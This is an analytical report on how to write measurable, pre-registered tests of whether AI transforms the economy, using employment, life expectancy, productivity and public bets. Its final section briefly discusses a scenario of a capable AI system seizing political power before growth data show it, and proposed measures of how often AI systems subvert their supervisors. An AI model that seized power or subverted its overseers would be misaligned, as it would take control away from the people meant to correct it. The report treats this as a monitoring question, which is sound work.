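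The second proposed test compares occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Researchers would publish a list of occupations ranked by exposure in 2027 and then follow workers aged 25 to 54, among whom there is little or no employment gap between exposed and unexposed occupations today. The test would pass if employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was at least 20 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed fifth, and GDP again grew by at least 4 percent a year. The test should use national records rather than data from one payroll company's clients, and exclude jobs that employers moved abroad.

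What happens to the least exposed jobs would help to interpret a pass.

| Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs | Output | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | Grows fast | AI replaces office work, and people move to tasks it cannot do |
| Fall | Fall | Grows fast | AI and robots replace workers in general |
| Fall | Fall | Shrinks | A recession |
| Little change | Little change | Grows normally | AI is ordinary software, or its effects have not arrived yet |

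The first result would fit the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti, in which physical and personal work becomes a larger part of the economy. Only the second would suggest that machines were removing labor as a limit on growth. An early indicator is the employment of young home health aides, whose work involves little that AI can do, and it is still rising.

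## Death rates and life expectancy

A fall in death rates is easier to judge than a fall in employment, which can be good or bad for people depending on why they stopped working. Rich countries also record almost every death. The American death rate reached a record low in 2025, but AI-discovered drugs cannot be the reason, since the FDA had not fully approved any. Japanese women had the highest life expectancy of women in any country, but it was still below its 2020 peak.

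### The two main measures

The number of deaths is a poor measure of health because it rises as a population ages. The United States had 3,094,593 deaths in 2025, about 22,000 more than in 2024, yet the death rate fell in every age group, according to Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*. The age-adjusted death rate removes the effect of aging by holding the mix of ages fixed:

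age-adjusted rate = sum over all age groups of (death rate in the group × the group's share of a standard population)

American statisticians use the 2000 population as their standard, and people aged 85 and older made up 1.55 percent of it. That group's death rate in 2025 was 12,787.5 per 100,000, so it contributed 12,787.5 × 0.0155 = 198 to the total of 689.2.

Period life expectancy is the average age at which newborns would die if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. At Japan's 2024 rates, 94,364 of every 100,000 girls would reach 65 and 50,168 would reach 90. The average age at death for all 100,000 would be 87.13 years, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024*. Real girls born in 2024 will live longer than that on average if death rates keep falling.

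Cohort life expectancy follows real people born in the same year, so nobody knows it for certain until nearly all of them have died. Period life expectancy is more useful for a test because it rises as soon as death rates fall.

### Why ending a disease adds so few years

About 26 of every 100 Japanese men would die of cancer at 2024 rates. If cancer disappeared, those men would still die of something else, on average about 12 years later. The gain for all men is therefore

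0.2559 × 12.2 = 3.1 years

The next table gives the ministry's figures for the main causes of death. The last row is a calculation from the same life tables. If every girl survived to 65, for example, life expectancy would be 65 plus the 24.38 years that women of that age have left.

| What disappears | Share of men who would die of it | Years added for men | Share of women who would die of it | Years added for women |
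|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 25.6% | 3.11 | 19.1% | 2.68 |
| Heart disease | 13.7% | 1.37 | 14.8% | 1.12 |
| Stroke | 6.1% | 0.64 | 6.5% | 0.55 |
| All three | 45.4% | 5.90 | 40.3% | 4.86 |
| Every death before age 65 | 10.4% | 3.38 | 5.6% | 2.25 |

Ending all three diseases would add more to life expectancy than the sum of the gains from ending each one alone, because someone saved from cancer could no longer die of a heart attack soon afterward. Even so, Japanese women would live to only about 92 on average.

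A Japanese woman's chance of dying within a year is 0.7 percent at 70, 2.3 percent at 80 and 9.5 percent at 90, so it doubles every five or six years. Halving the death rate at every age would give each woman the risks of someone five or six years younger, and add about that much to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 87 to 150 this way would take more than ten halvings, which would reduce death rates more than a thousandfold. A life expectancy of 150 would almost certainly require treatments that slow aging itself.

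### A doubled lifespan or a natural limit

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A few researchers make many of these discoveries, and often could have made them much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because many of them do not depend on one another.

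Amodei also suggests that lifespans could double to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But that rise was also a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would bring life expectancy to only 110. The earlier gains also came largely from preventing child deaths, which are now rare in rich countries.

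The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024). They studied Hong Kong, the eight countries where people live longest, and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-living populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that even in Hong Kong, only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

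A gain in life expectancy of six and a half years between 1990 and 2019 is about 2.7 months a year, which is not especially slow. The case for a limit therefore depends on gains having slowed within that period. Olshansky's 1990 estimate of the limit, about 85 years, was also slightly too low. Life expectancy in Hong Kong, averaged across men and women, was about 85.6 years in 2024.

Olshansky and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Olshansky calls the limit on life expectancy "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks treatments for aging could break through it. Amodei accepts that such treatments are hard to test because aging takes decades, but hopes AI will find faster ways to predict their effects. Olshansky's data come from a period when medicine fought diseases one at a time, so they are good evidence of what continuing that approach would achieve but weak evidence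 about drugs that slow aging.

### Whether gains are slowing

In 2002 the demographers James Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year, or 2.5 years a decade, for 160 years. Japanese women have held the record since 1985. Their life expectancy rose by 2.7 years in the 1990s, 1.7 in the 2000s and 1.4 in the 2010s. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the record never rose quite steadily, because progress against infectious diseases was faster than later progress against heart disease.

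*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s life expectancy there rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19 the yearly gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women. The slowdown was greatest in regions where people already died younger, and it was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74.

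Bonnet and colleagues describe gains in life expectancy in the leading tenth of regions as remarkably stable, and take this as a sign that lives can keep getting longer. "Stable" describes men's gains better than women's. Women's gains in those regions fell by about a quarter, from 60 days a year in the 1990s to 44 in the 2010s, while men's fell from 90 to 77.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six forecasting methods to estimate how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For later births, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37 to 52 percent, and none of these later cohorts is forecast to live to 100 on average.

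These forecasts extend past trends, so they cannot account for a medical breakthrough. But in Switzerland, one of the leading countries, 70 percent of the slowdown comes from deaths before age 20, which have already happened or been avoided. Returning to the old pace would take much faster progress against deaths in old age. Even when Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast rate of improvement, Swiss gains stayed well below those of the early 20th century.

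### How quickly past treatments reduced deaths

Three treatments show how soon a medical advance can affect death rates.

| Treatment | From discovery to use | From use to fewer deaths | Size of the fall in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfa drugs | 4 years (1932 to late 1936) | About a year | By 1943 the drugs had cut deaths from childbirth by 24–36%, pneumonia by 17–32% and scarlet fever by 52–65% |
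| Penicillin | 14 years (1928 to 1942), or 17 to general sale | A few years at most | Deaths from all infectious diseases fell about 70% from 1938 to 1952, with help from other drugs |
| Combination HIV therapy | 13 years (1983 to 1996), counted from the discovery of the virus | Less than a year | HIV deaths fell 62% from 1995 to 1997 |

Sulfa drugs were the first effective treatment for several common infections. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, by the economists Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith, estimates that the drugs reduced total American mortality by only 2 to 3 percent and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy.

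Penicillin took longer to reach patients. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect on bacteria in 1928 but could not purify it, and it attracted little work until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford in the late 1930s. This delay supports Amodei's argument, because it happened mostly because too few people were working on the problem. Companies then had to learn how to make the drug in bulk, and American pharmacies could not sell it freely until 1945.

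*The future of antibiotics* estimates that antibiotics lowered a patient's risk of dying by 25 percentage points for pneumonia caught outside a hospital and by 75 points for infections of the heart's lining. Their effect on national death rates is harder to isolate because sulfa drugs were already in use when penicillin arrived and, as Christensen (2021) notes in *Drugs That Changed Society*, sanitation and living standards were also improving.

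HIV gives the clearest evidence. Doctors began combining the new protease inhibitors with older drugs around the start of 1996. Frank Palella and colleagues followed Americans with advanced infections and found that their death rate fell by 70 percent between early 1995 and mid-1997. Nationally, HIV deaths fell from 43,115 in 1995 to 16,516 in 1997. Yet that drop equaled only about 1 percent of all American deaths, so one of the fastest medical successes on record barely changed life expectancy.

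Deaths can therefore fall within a year or two once many patients receive an effective treatment. Most of the delay comes from finding the treatment, testing it and making enough of it. This is encouraging for people who expect AI to speed up medicine, but all three treatments helped people who would otherwise have died soon. Prevention takes longer to reduce deaths. In 2006, girls began receiving the vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, but most women who die of that cancer are middle-aged or older, so much of the benefit is still to come. A drug that slowed aging from midlife might take even longer.

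### The latest figures

| Measure | Latest figure | Published | Delay after the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US age-adjusted death rate | 689.2 per 100,000 in 2025 (provisional) | July 2026 | 7 months |
| US life expectancy | 79.0 years in 2024 | January 2026 | 13 months |
| Life expectancy of Japanese women | 87.33 years in 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |

American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024 to its highest level on record, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). The final figures usually appear 11 months after the end of the year, but those for 2024 were late. Deaths from overdoses and other injuries take longest to count because someone has to investigate them.

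The Star's *Women top last year’s global life expectancy rankings* (2026) reports that South Korean women have the second-highest life expectancy among women, at 86.6 years, after Japanese women, and that Swedish men have the highest among men, at 82.52 years. Comparisons between countries can take longer to produce than national figures because governments publish at different times. The Japanese ministry's 2024 tables had to use 2023 data for Spain and South Korea. They list Hong Kong separately, although its women had a life expectancy of 88.41 years, so a test has to specify whether territories count.

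The American death rate fell by 4.6 percent in 2025, but much of that fall may be due to a change in how the population was estimated. About half of the fall comes from people aged 85 and older. Deaths in that group rose by 1 percent, while its estimated population grew by 9 percent, far more than would be expected in one year. Ahmad and colleagues note that the estimation method changed between 2024 and 2025. If the group had grown by 3 percent instead, the overall death rate would have fallen by a little under 3 percent. A new estimation method could therefore look like a medical advance in a test based on one year's change.

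### What else changes death rates

About 70,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2025, and experts quoted by KRDO think a sharp decline in such deaths did much to lower the national death rate. The age breakdown suggests a smaller role that year, since people aged 15 to 54 account for only 15 percent of the overall fall. Overdoses affect life expectancy more than they affect the death rate, because a death at 30 removes many more years of life than a death at 88.

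**Epidemics.** Life expectancy for American men fell by 2.1 years in 2020 and 0.7 in 2021, then rose by 1.3 in 2022, according to *Estimating changes in life expectancy in Hong Kong during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The 2022 rise followed those losses, but on its own it would look like a revolution in medicine. Japan's latest increase is also partly a recovery. Its health ministry credits fewer deaths from Covid-19, as well as from cancer and heart disease, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025*.

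**Smoking.** *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress and the Role of Smoking* (Ebeling and Peters, 2025) gives an estimate of 175 million tobacco deaths worldwide between 1990 and 2021. Smoking often kills people decades after they start, so death rates in the 2030s will partly reflect how many people smoked in the late 20th century.

**Weight and weight-loss drugs.** *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* finds that body weight rose steadily over those three decades, while progress against heart disease and cancer slowed in many countries after 2011. New weight-loss drugs could partly reverse these trends. In a 2023 trial of 17,604 overweight people with heart disease, those who took semaglutide, sold as Wegovy, were 19 percent less likely to die during the study than those given a placebo. Chemists developed semaglutide long before today's AI, so a fall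 in heart deaths over the next decade could have little to do with AI.

### Measures that distinguish better

Deaths from a single disease are easier to connect to AI than deaths from all causes. Researchers would choose the disease when an AI-discovered drug for it was approved, project the disease's existing death rate forward, and compare countries that adopted the drug early with those that adopted it late. Of the three leading AI-discovered candidates, only rentosertib is for a disease that kills most people who have it. A cure for psoriasis would improve many lives but barely change death rates. If Insilico keeps to its schedule for rentosertib, deaths from pulmonary fibrosis could start to fall in about 2031.

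A fall in deaths from one disease, even one as steep as the fall in HIV deaths, would show only that AI had helped produce one excellent medicine. That would be consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and Amodei's. If deaths from several unrelated diseases halved within a few years of one another, the evidence for transformative AI would be much stronger, because the only close precedent is the arrival of antibiotics.

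Life expectancy in the country where it is highest measures the combined effect of such advances. It is also less sensitive than the American figure to overdoses and other problems that some countries have already avoided. If AI delivered a century of progress in ten years, this measure would rise unmistakably, by 25 years on Oeppen and Vaupel's line or by 14 years at the slower pace of the 2010s.

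### A proposed test

This report proposes testing whether the highest female life expectancy in any country of at least 5 million people rises by at least 4 years between 2028 and 2038. Territories such as Hong Kong would not count. Both figures would be three-year averages centered on those years. If the first average was below the 2020 record of 87.71 years, the rise would be measured from that record instead, so that recovery from an epidemic could not produce a pass.

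A four-year gain in life expectancy is about what Japanese women gained in the 2010s plus what they would gain if all cancer were eliminated. The largest ten-year gain in the ministry's five-yearly figures since Japan took the lead is 2.7 years. A gain between 2.7 and 4 years would be inconclusive. If the gain reached four years, researchers would still have to determine which causes of death had declined and whether treatments that AI helped to discover were responsible, since better weight-loss drugs alone might account for part of the gain.

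Suppose the chance of passing is 20 percent if AI is transformative and 0.5 percent if it is ordinary software. Starting from even odds, a pass would raise the probability of transformative AI to 98 percent, but a failure would lower it only to 45 percent. Transformative AI could fail the test because it could transform factories and offices by 2038 while its best medicines were still in trials, or while drugs that slow aging had not been in use long enough to save many lives. A failure would count more heavily against Amodei's forecast if both sides had agreed by 2028 that powerful AI existed. The data for 2039 would not be complete until late 2040.

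## How to write a test that both sides would accept

A test needs more than a threshold and a deadline, such as a four-year rise in life expectancy by 2038. Two people who agree on both can still argue afterward about which release of the data counts, whether a war excuses the result, and who decides. Economists and forecasters have tried several ways to write terms that leave less room for argument.

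### The parts of a registered test

Nobody can score the claim that "AI will transform construction", because "transform" could mean cheaper buildings, fewer workers or more data centers. "AI will let builders complete more homes per hour of work" is better because it names an outcome, but it lacks an amount and a date. The table adds both, with illustrative probabilities.

| Part | Entry for the construction test | Argument it prevents |
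|---|---|---|
| Series and publisher | Floor area of new homes completed (Census Bureau), divided by hours of work on them, including subcontractors and prefabrication plants (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Whether one company's impressive robots count |
| Data vintage | The figures available on December 31, 2035 | Which revision is right |
| Baseline | No growth, given five decades of stagnation or decline | How much would have happened anyway |
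| Threshold | A rise of at least 25%; from 10% up to 25% is inconclusive | What "transform" means |
| Window | 2028 to 2033, using three-year averages centered on those years | Whether the change is still on its way |
| Probability of a pass | 25% if AI is transformative, 2% if it is ordinary software | Whether the result was a surprise |
| Void conditions | An agency stops publishing the data, or changes its method without overlapping figures | Whether a broken series still counts |
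| Judge | Three economists: each side names one, and those two choose the third | Who rules on doubtful cases |

The first row takes the most work because electricians and roofers repair old homes as well as working on new ones, so someone has to estimate how many of their hours went into new building. Both sides should agree on a method for this estimate and test it on past data before 2028. If the measure rose by 25 percent in an earlier five-year period, the threshold is too low.

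The probabilities matter as much as the threshold. Someone who never states a probability can call any result unsurprising. With these probabilities, a pass would raise a person's estimate that AI is transformative from 50 to 93 percent, while a failure would lower it only to 43 percent.

### Christiano's criterion

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic criterion for whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. Growth would average about 19 percent a year for four years before it reached 100 percent in a single year. Christiano later put the chance of the opposite at roughly 30 percent.

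The criterion doesn't require a definition of AGI or a guess about when AI will arrive. But it tests how suddenly explosive growth begins, not whether it will begin. If AI is ordinary software, neither doubling happens and the question is never resolved.

The wording also needs a rule about overlap. If output doubles during 2040, it has automatically doubled over the four years ending in 2040. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, avoids the overlap by requiring the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling starts.

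*A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the deeper problem that AI could improve gradually and still affect GDP suddenly. Suppose AI's part of the economy grows tenfold every year and the rest grows 3 percent. If AI starts at 1 percent of output, total output goes from 100 to 112, 205 and 1,108 over three years. The first one-year doubling begins after the second year, when output is already 2.2 times its level four years earlier, so the arrival counts as gradual. If AI starts at 3 percent, output goes from 100 to 130 and then 403. The first doubling begins after only one year, when output is less than 1.5 times its level four years earlier, so the arrival counts as sudden. AI grows at the same steady rate in both cases, and the only difference is its share of output when the calendar year begins.

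The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the criterion for another reason. In a debate published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky expects world GDP to stay on trend "up until the world ends abruptly". If he is right, the argument will be settled in his favor only when nobody is left to judge it.

### Bets on growth and jobs

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on American productivity. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' very similar nonfarm business series has averaged 2.3 percent since late 2019, so Brynjolfsson would probably win even if it slowed to 0.8 percent a year from now on.

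The bet's data series and dates are exact, but a win would be weak evidence about AI because the threshold is below the average since 1947 and the terms don't require AI to be the cause. The bet is a better test of Gordon's pessimism about growth.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set a much higher bar. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, explains that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years requires growth of 7.2 percent a year. At these stakes the bet favors Karnofsky if the chance of either outcome is above one in six, and Caplan if it is below. (Karnofsky may want better odds than that, since $5,000 could be worth little in a world that has quadrupled its output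 or lost half of it.)

A collapse in world output counts as a win for Karnofsky, so an AI catastrophe could not be taken as evidence that AI had changed nothing. But a nuclear war unrelated to AI could also halve world output and give him the win. Under the terms, Caplan is the judge, with three named replacements, and must count production that official figures miss, such as machines building things in space. This guards against bad statistics by relying on the honesty of one of the two bettors. Karnofsky trusts Caplan enough to accept that, but strangers would need a panel of judges.

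In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a $5,000 bet that the American economy would remain "normal" for three years, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. The 17 conditions, which zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, copies in full, must all hold on February 14, 2029 for deBoer to win. They include:

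- unemployment of no more than 18 percent
- real GDP between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its level in February 2026
- productivity growth of no more than 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over three years
- no occupational category that has lost half its jobs

TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that Alexander preferred a ten-year bet and that the two had not settled on terms.

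Alexander's preference is reasonable, because Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which would leave the economy about six weeks to respond. But deBoer had a reason for such wide limits. In a comment on the economist Arnold Kling's newsletter, he pointed out that unemployment had recently reached 15 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, so with tighter limits he could lose the bet because of some other disaster.

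The condition on occupations, by contrast, is too easy to break. Readers of deBoer's newsletter objected that some categories are tiny, and one suggested counting only those with at least a million jobs.

Another reader there describes a bet with the AI Futures Project that real American GDP will not grow by more than 20 percent a year over any five-year period ending by 2030. The reader set the limit at about 1.5 times the historical record of 13.3 percent, which is a clear and repeatable rule. But the dates almost determine the result, because if the economy grows by 2.5 percent in both 2026 and 2027, it would then have to grow by 33 percent a year for three years to exceed the limit.

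In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025), Grilo bets that American unemployment in 2027 will be below 8 percent. The bet is still open. Unemployment stayed above 8 percent for more than three years after the 2008 financial crisis, so an ordinary deep recession could make Grilo lose. Under the terms, the figure published by FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, will decide the bet unless both sides agree that its definition or reliability has changed significantly. The terms do not cover what happens if they disagree about that.

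Unlike the other bets, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives a probability from each side. Remmelt puts the chance of a crash that meets the bet's criteria at about a quarter, and Marcus puts it at about 4 percent. Remmelt therefore considers a crash about six times as likely as Marcus does, and an undecided observer can use that ratio without joining the bet. But both expect AI to develop more gradually than *AI 2027* describes, so the result will not show whether AI is transformative.

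### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 with dated, numerical predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 of them with what happened and converts each result into a pace, where 100 percent means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace was about 65 percent.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
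|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when that company is worth $500 billion | June | October |

The overall score depends on choices the group made after it knew the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Using categories is sensible because computing power is only one part of AI progress, but pre-registering the test would have fixed the weights in April 2025.

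Mistakes in the original forecast caused similar trouble. The group's published graph of how long a coding task AI could complete contained an error. Progress ran at 66 percent of the pace on that graph but 104 percent of the pace the group's model actually implied. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project explained that METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, came out only after the scenario. Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90 percent, but it had dropped some of the older predictions by then, so the new estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

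A test needs a judge to decide doubtful cases. The scenario predicted that chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly prompted it, and the authors could not decide whether the incident counted.

The grade measures how accurate one scenario was. It cannot show which view of AI is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor made no numerical predictions for the same quantities. Events running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace could match what they expect or be much faster. The graded predictions were also about AI models, computing power and company finances, not factories or death rates.

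AI Digest's survey comes closer to a fair contest because many people forecast the same quantities before the 2025 results were known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the results. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents overestimated the SWE-bench score for the end of 2025 (88 percent forecast, 81 percent actual) but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasters can therefore expect too much benchmark progress and still underestimate revenue, which is a reason not to use one measure as a substitute for the other.

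### A worked example with two measures

Suppose both sides register two of the tests proposed for 2028 to 2033. One passes if American output per hour grows by at least 4 percent a year, and the other if industrial electricity use grows by at least 5 percent a year along with industrial production. The probabilities below are illustrative. Here "transformative" means that AI starts to transform the economy by the early 2030s.

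| Test | Chance of a pass if AI is transformative | Chance if it is ordinary software | Likelihood ratio for a pass | Likelihood ratio for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
| Industrial electricity | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.72 |

If the tests were independent within each view, passing both would give a likelihood ratio of 20 × 10 = 200. Someone who started at 50:50 would then put the probability that AI is transformative at 200 ÷ 201, or 99.5 percent.

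But the tests are not independent. Even if AI is ordinary software, a manufacturing boom with some other cause could raise both productivity and electricity use. Suppose that in that case the chance of an electricity pass, given a productivity pass, is 40 percent instead of 3 percent. If AI is transformative, suppose it is 60 percent instead of 30 percent. The likelihood ratio for two passes is then

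(0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.40) = 0.24 ÷ 0.008 = 30

After a pass on the productivity test, a pass on the electricity test multiplies the odds by only 1.5, not 10. The next table gives the probability that AI is transformative after each possible result.

| Result | If the tests are independent | If they are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 99.5% | 97% |
| Only productivity passes | 94% | 93% |
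| Only electricity passes | 86% | 73% |
| Neither passes | 31% | 36% |

Correlation between the electricity and productivity tests weakens the evidence from two failures as well as from two passes. It matters most when only the electricity test is passed, because a real transformation would usually have raised productivity too.

Betting markets offer a rough check on how strongly people expect economic measures to move together. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* gives separate odds for deBoer's conditions, including 86, 85, 85, 78 and 71 percent for five of them. If those five were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 34 percent. Yet Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all 17 hold at 61 percent. The two markets may have had different traders, but a gap that large suggests people expect most of the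 conditions to hold or fail together.

A second measure adds more if the things that could cause a false pass on it differ from those that could cause one on the first. Productivity and life expectancy therefore make a better pair than productivity and electricity. A factory boom could raise both productivity and electricity use, but it would not lengthen lives. Nor would a new weight-loss drug that lengthened lives double the output of steel. The disadvantage of using life expectancy is that the test would take longer to give a result.

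Neither test would do much to distinguish ordinary software from AI that changes a great deal over several decades, because people who hold either view would expect both tests to fail.

### Common ways for a test to fail

With enough measures, some will pass by chance. If eight independent tests each had a 2 percent chance of passing when AI was ordinary software, the chance of at least one pass would be 15 percent. The chance of at least two would be only 1 percent, so both sides could agree in advance that a single pass is not enough. Multiple false passes are more likely if the tests are correlated, which is a reason to name one or two main tests and treat the rest as supporting evidence. DeBoer's offer has the same problem in reverse, since the bet can be lost on any one of 17 conditions. The blogger zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except the one about occupations.

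Some thresholds are useless because everyone expects the same result. "More data centers by 2028" is useless for this reason, and "unemployment above 18 percent by early 2029" is nearly useless because hardly anyone expects it that soon. Both sides can spot this problem before the test begins by comparing their stated probabilities, since the likelihood ratios will be close to one.

Companies can also meet a target without producing the change it represents. A robot maker can sell machines to buyers who only want them for demonstrations, and a drug company can call an ordinary discovery AI-driven. A single company can do little to change national output per hour or the number of deaths, but tests that depend on company decisions, such as the one for AI-discovered drugs, need an outside panel with access to the records. Commentators can also have a stake in the result. The Decoder's *Stanford's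 Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson, who sees AI's effect in the recent figures, co-founded an AI consulting firm. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to judge the result by rules written in advance.

Official statistics can change after people have drawn conclusions from them. Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, partly because the government had lowered its estimate of job growth. Producing the same output in fewer hours means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth (Fortune, 2026).

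A statistical agency can also become less reliable. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and a government shutdown that fall left the bureau without an unemployment rate for October. A test that runs until 2033 should therefore name a backup for each series. Unemployment insurance records could serve as a check on the jobs figures, and utilities' sales could serve as a check on the electricity figures. The terms should also specify how far the two sources must differ before the judges intervene.

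Wars and recessions can hide AI's effects or imitate them. A recession could keep productivity below the threshold even as AI spread, while mobilization for a war could raise industrial electricity use without AI. A loosely worded clause for voiding the test would give the losing side an easy excuse, so the clause should depend on a number, such as military spending above 10 percent of GDP. For recessions, extending the test window by the length of the downturn is better than canceling the test. If AI itself causes the disaster, the judges should record that as a separate result, because voiding the test would discard strong evidence that AI was not ordinary software.

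### When the cause matters

A test has to establish that AI caused a change if something else could plausibly have produced a change of that size. For example, CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pattern of the current productivity recovery across industries looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept through the pandemic than like a benefit from technology. Heavy investment is another possible cause of the recovery, which is why RAND, a policy research organization, treats total factor productivity (TFP) as the broader measure of lasting change.

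If a change is large enough, its cause is obvious. Kokotajlo makes this point about world growth, asking what besides AI could speed it up in the next 20 years and dismissing space mining, fusion power and 3D printing as unlikely. If American output per hour grew by 10 percent a year for five years, no plausible reform or investment boom could explain it.

The productivity test could therefore have two levels. Growth of 8 percent a year or more would count automatically. Growth between 4 and 8 percent would count only if it also passed a check on whether AI was the cause, and both sides would have to write down that check in advance. For example, they could rank industries by how much they used AI in 2028 and require productivity to accelerate at least twice as much in the top half as in the bottom half. They would have to publish the ranking before 2028 ended. The check would still be imperfect,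 because AI used in one industry can make another more productive.

The same rule applies to health. Four extra years of life expectancy would need a check on the cause, but 20 extra years would not.

### Whether the results would come too late

Kokotajlo's main objection to GDP is that it could stay on trend until after people had lost the ability to prevent a disaster. Speeding up the economy requires new factories and AI cheap enough to replace millions of workers, but seizing political power might take only one very capable system, even one that cost a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo compares this with the European conquest of the Americas, most of which happened before world growth took off.

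A commenter on the essay replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, up from 0.14 percent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the history was weaker support than it had seemed, but still thought growth might give little or no warning of an AI disaster.

Despite this objection, outcome measures can still help settle the economic dispute, but they cannot provide early warning. The productivity test would not have a result until 2034, so a government that waited for it would learn about a dangerous acceleration years after it began. Early signals would have to come from AI companies.

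*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert the people supervising them. The paper recommends reading the measures together because none is reliable alone. For instance, if companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. The paper also suggests that governments collect some of this information confidentially.

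These signals could also make the later tests more informative. The two sides could state a second set of probabilities that apply only if AI has taken over nearly all research at the leading companies by the end of 2028. Someone who expects explosive growth might then raise the chance of passing the productivity test from 40 to 60 percent, while someone who expects ordinary software might raise it from 2 to 5 percent. A failure in 2033 would then lower the probability of transformative AI from 50 percent to 30 percent rather than 38 percent, because people who expected explosive growth could no longer say that the AI they had in mind had not arrived.

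Governments can act on an early signal without first settling the economic argument. In their joint essay for Asterisk, the two camps agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would be a small burden and easy to reverse, so even a 10 percent chance of such an improvement could justify it. A long halt to AI development would do far more harm if the fear proved wrong, so it would need stronger evidence.
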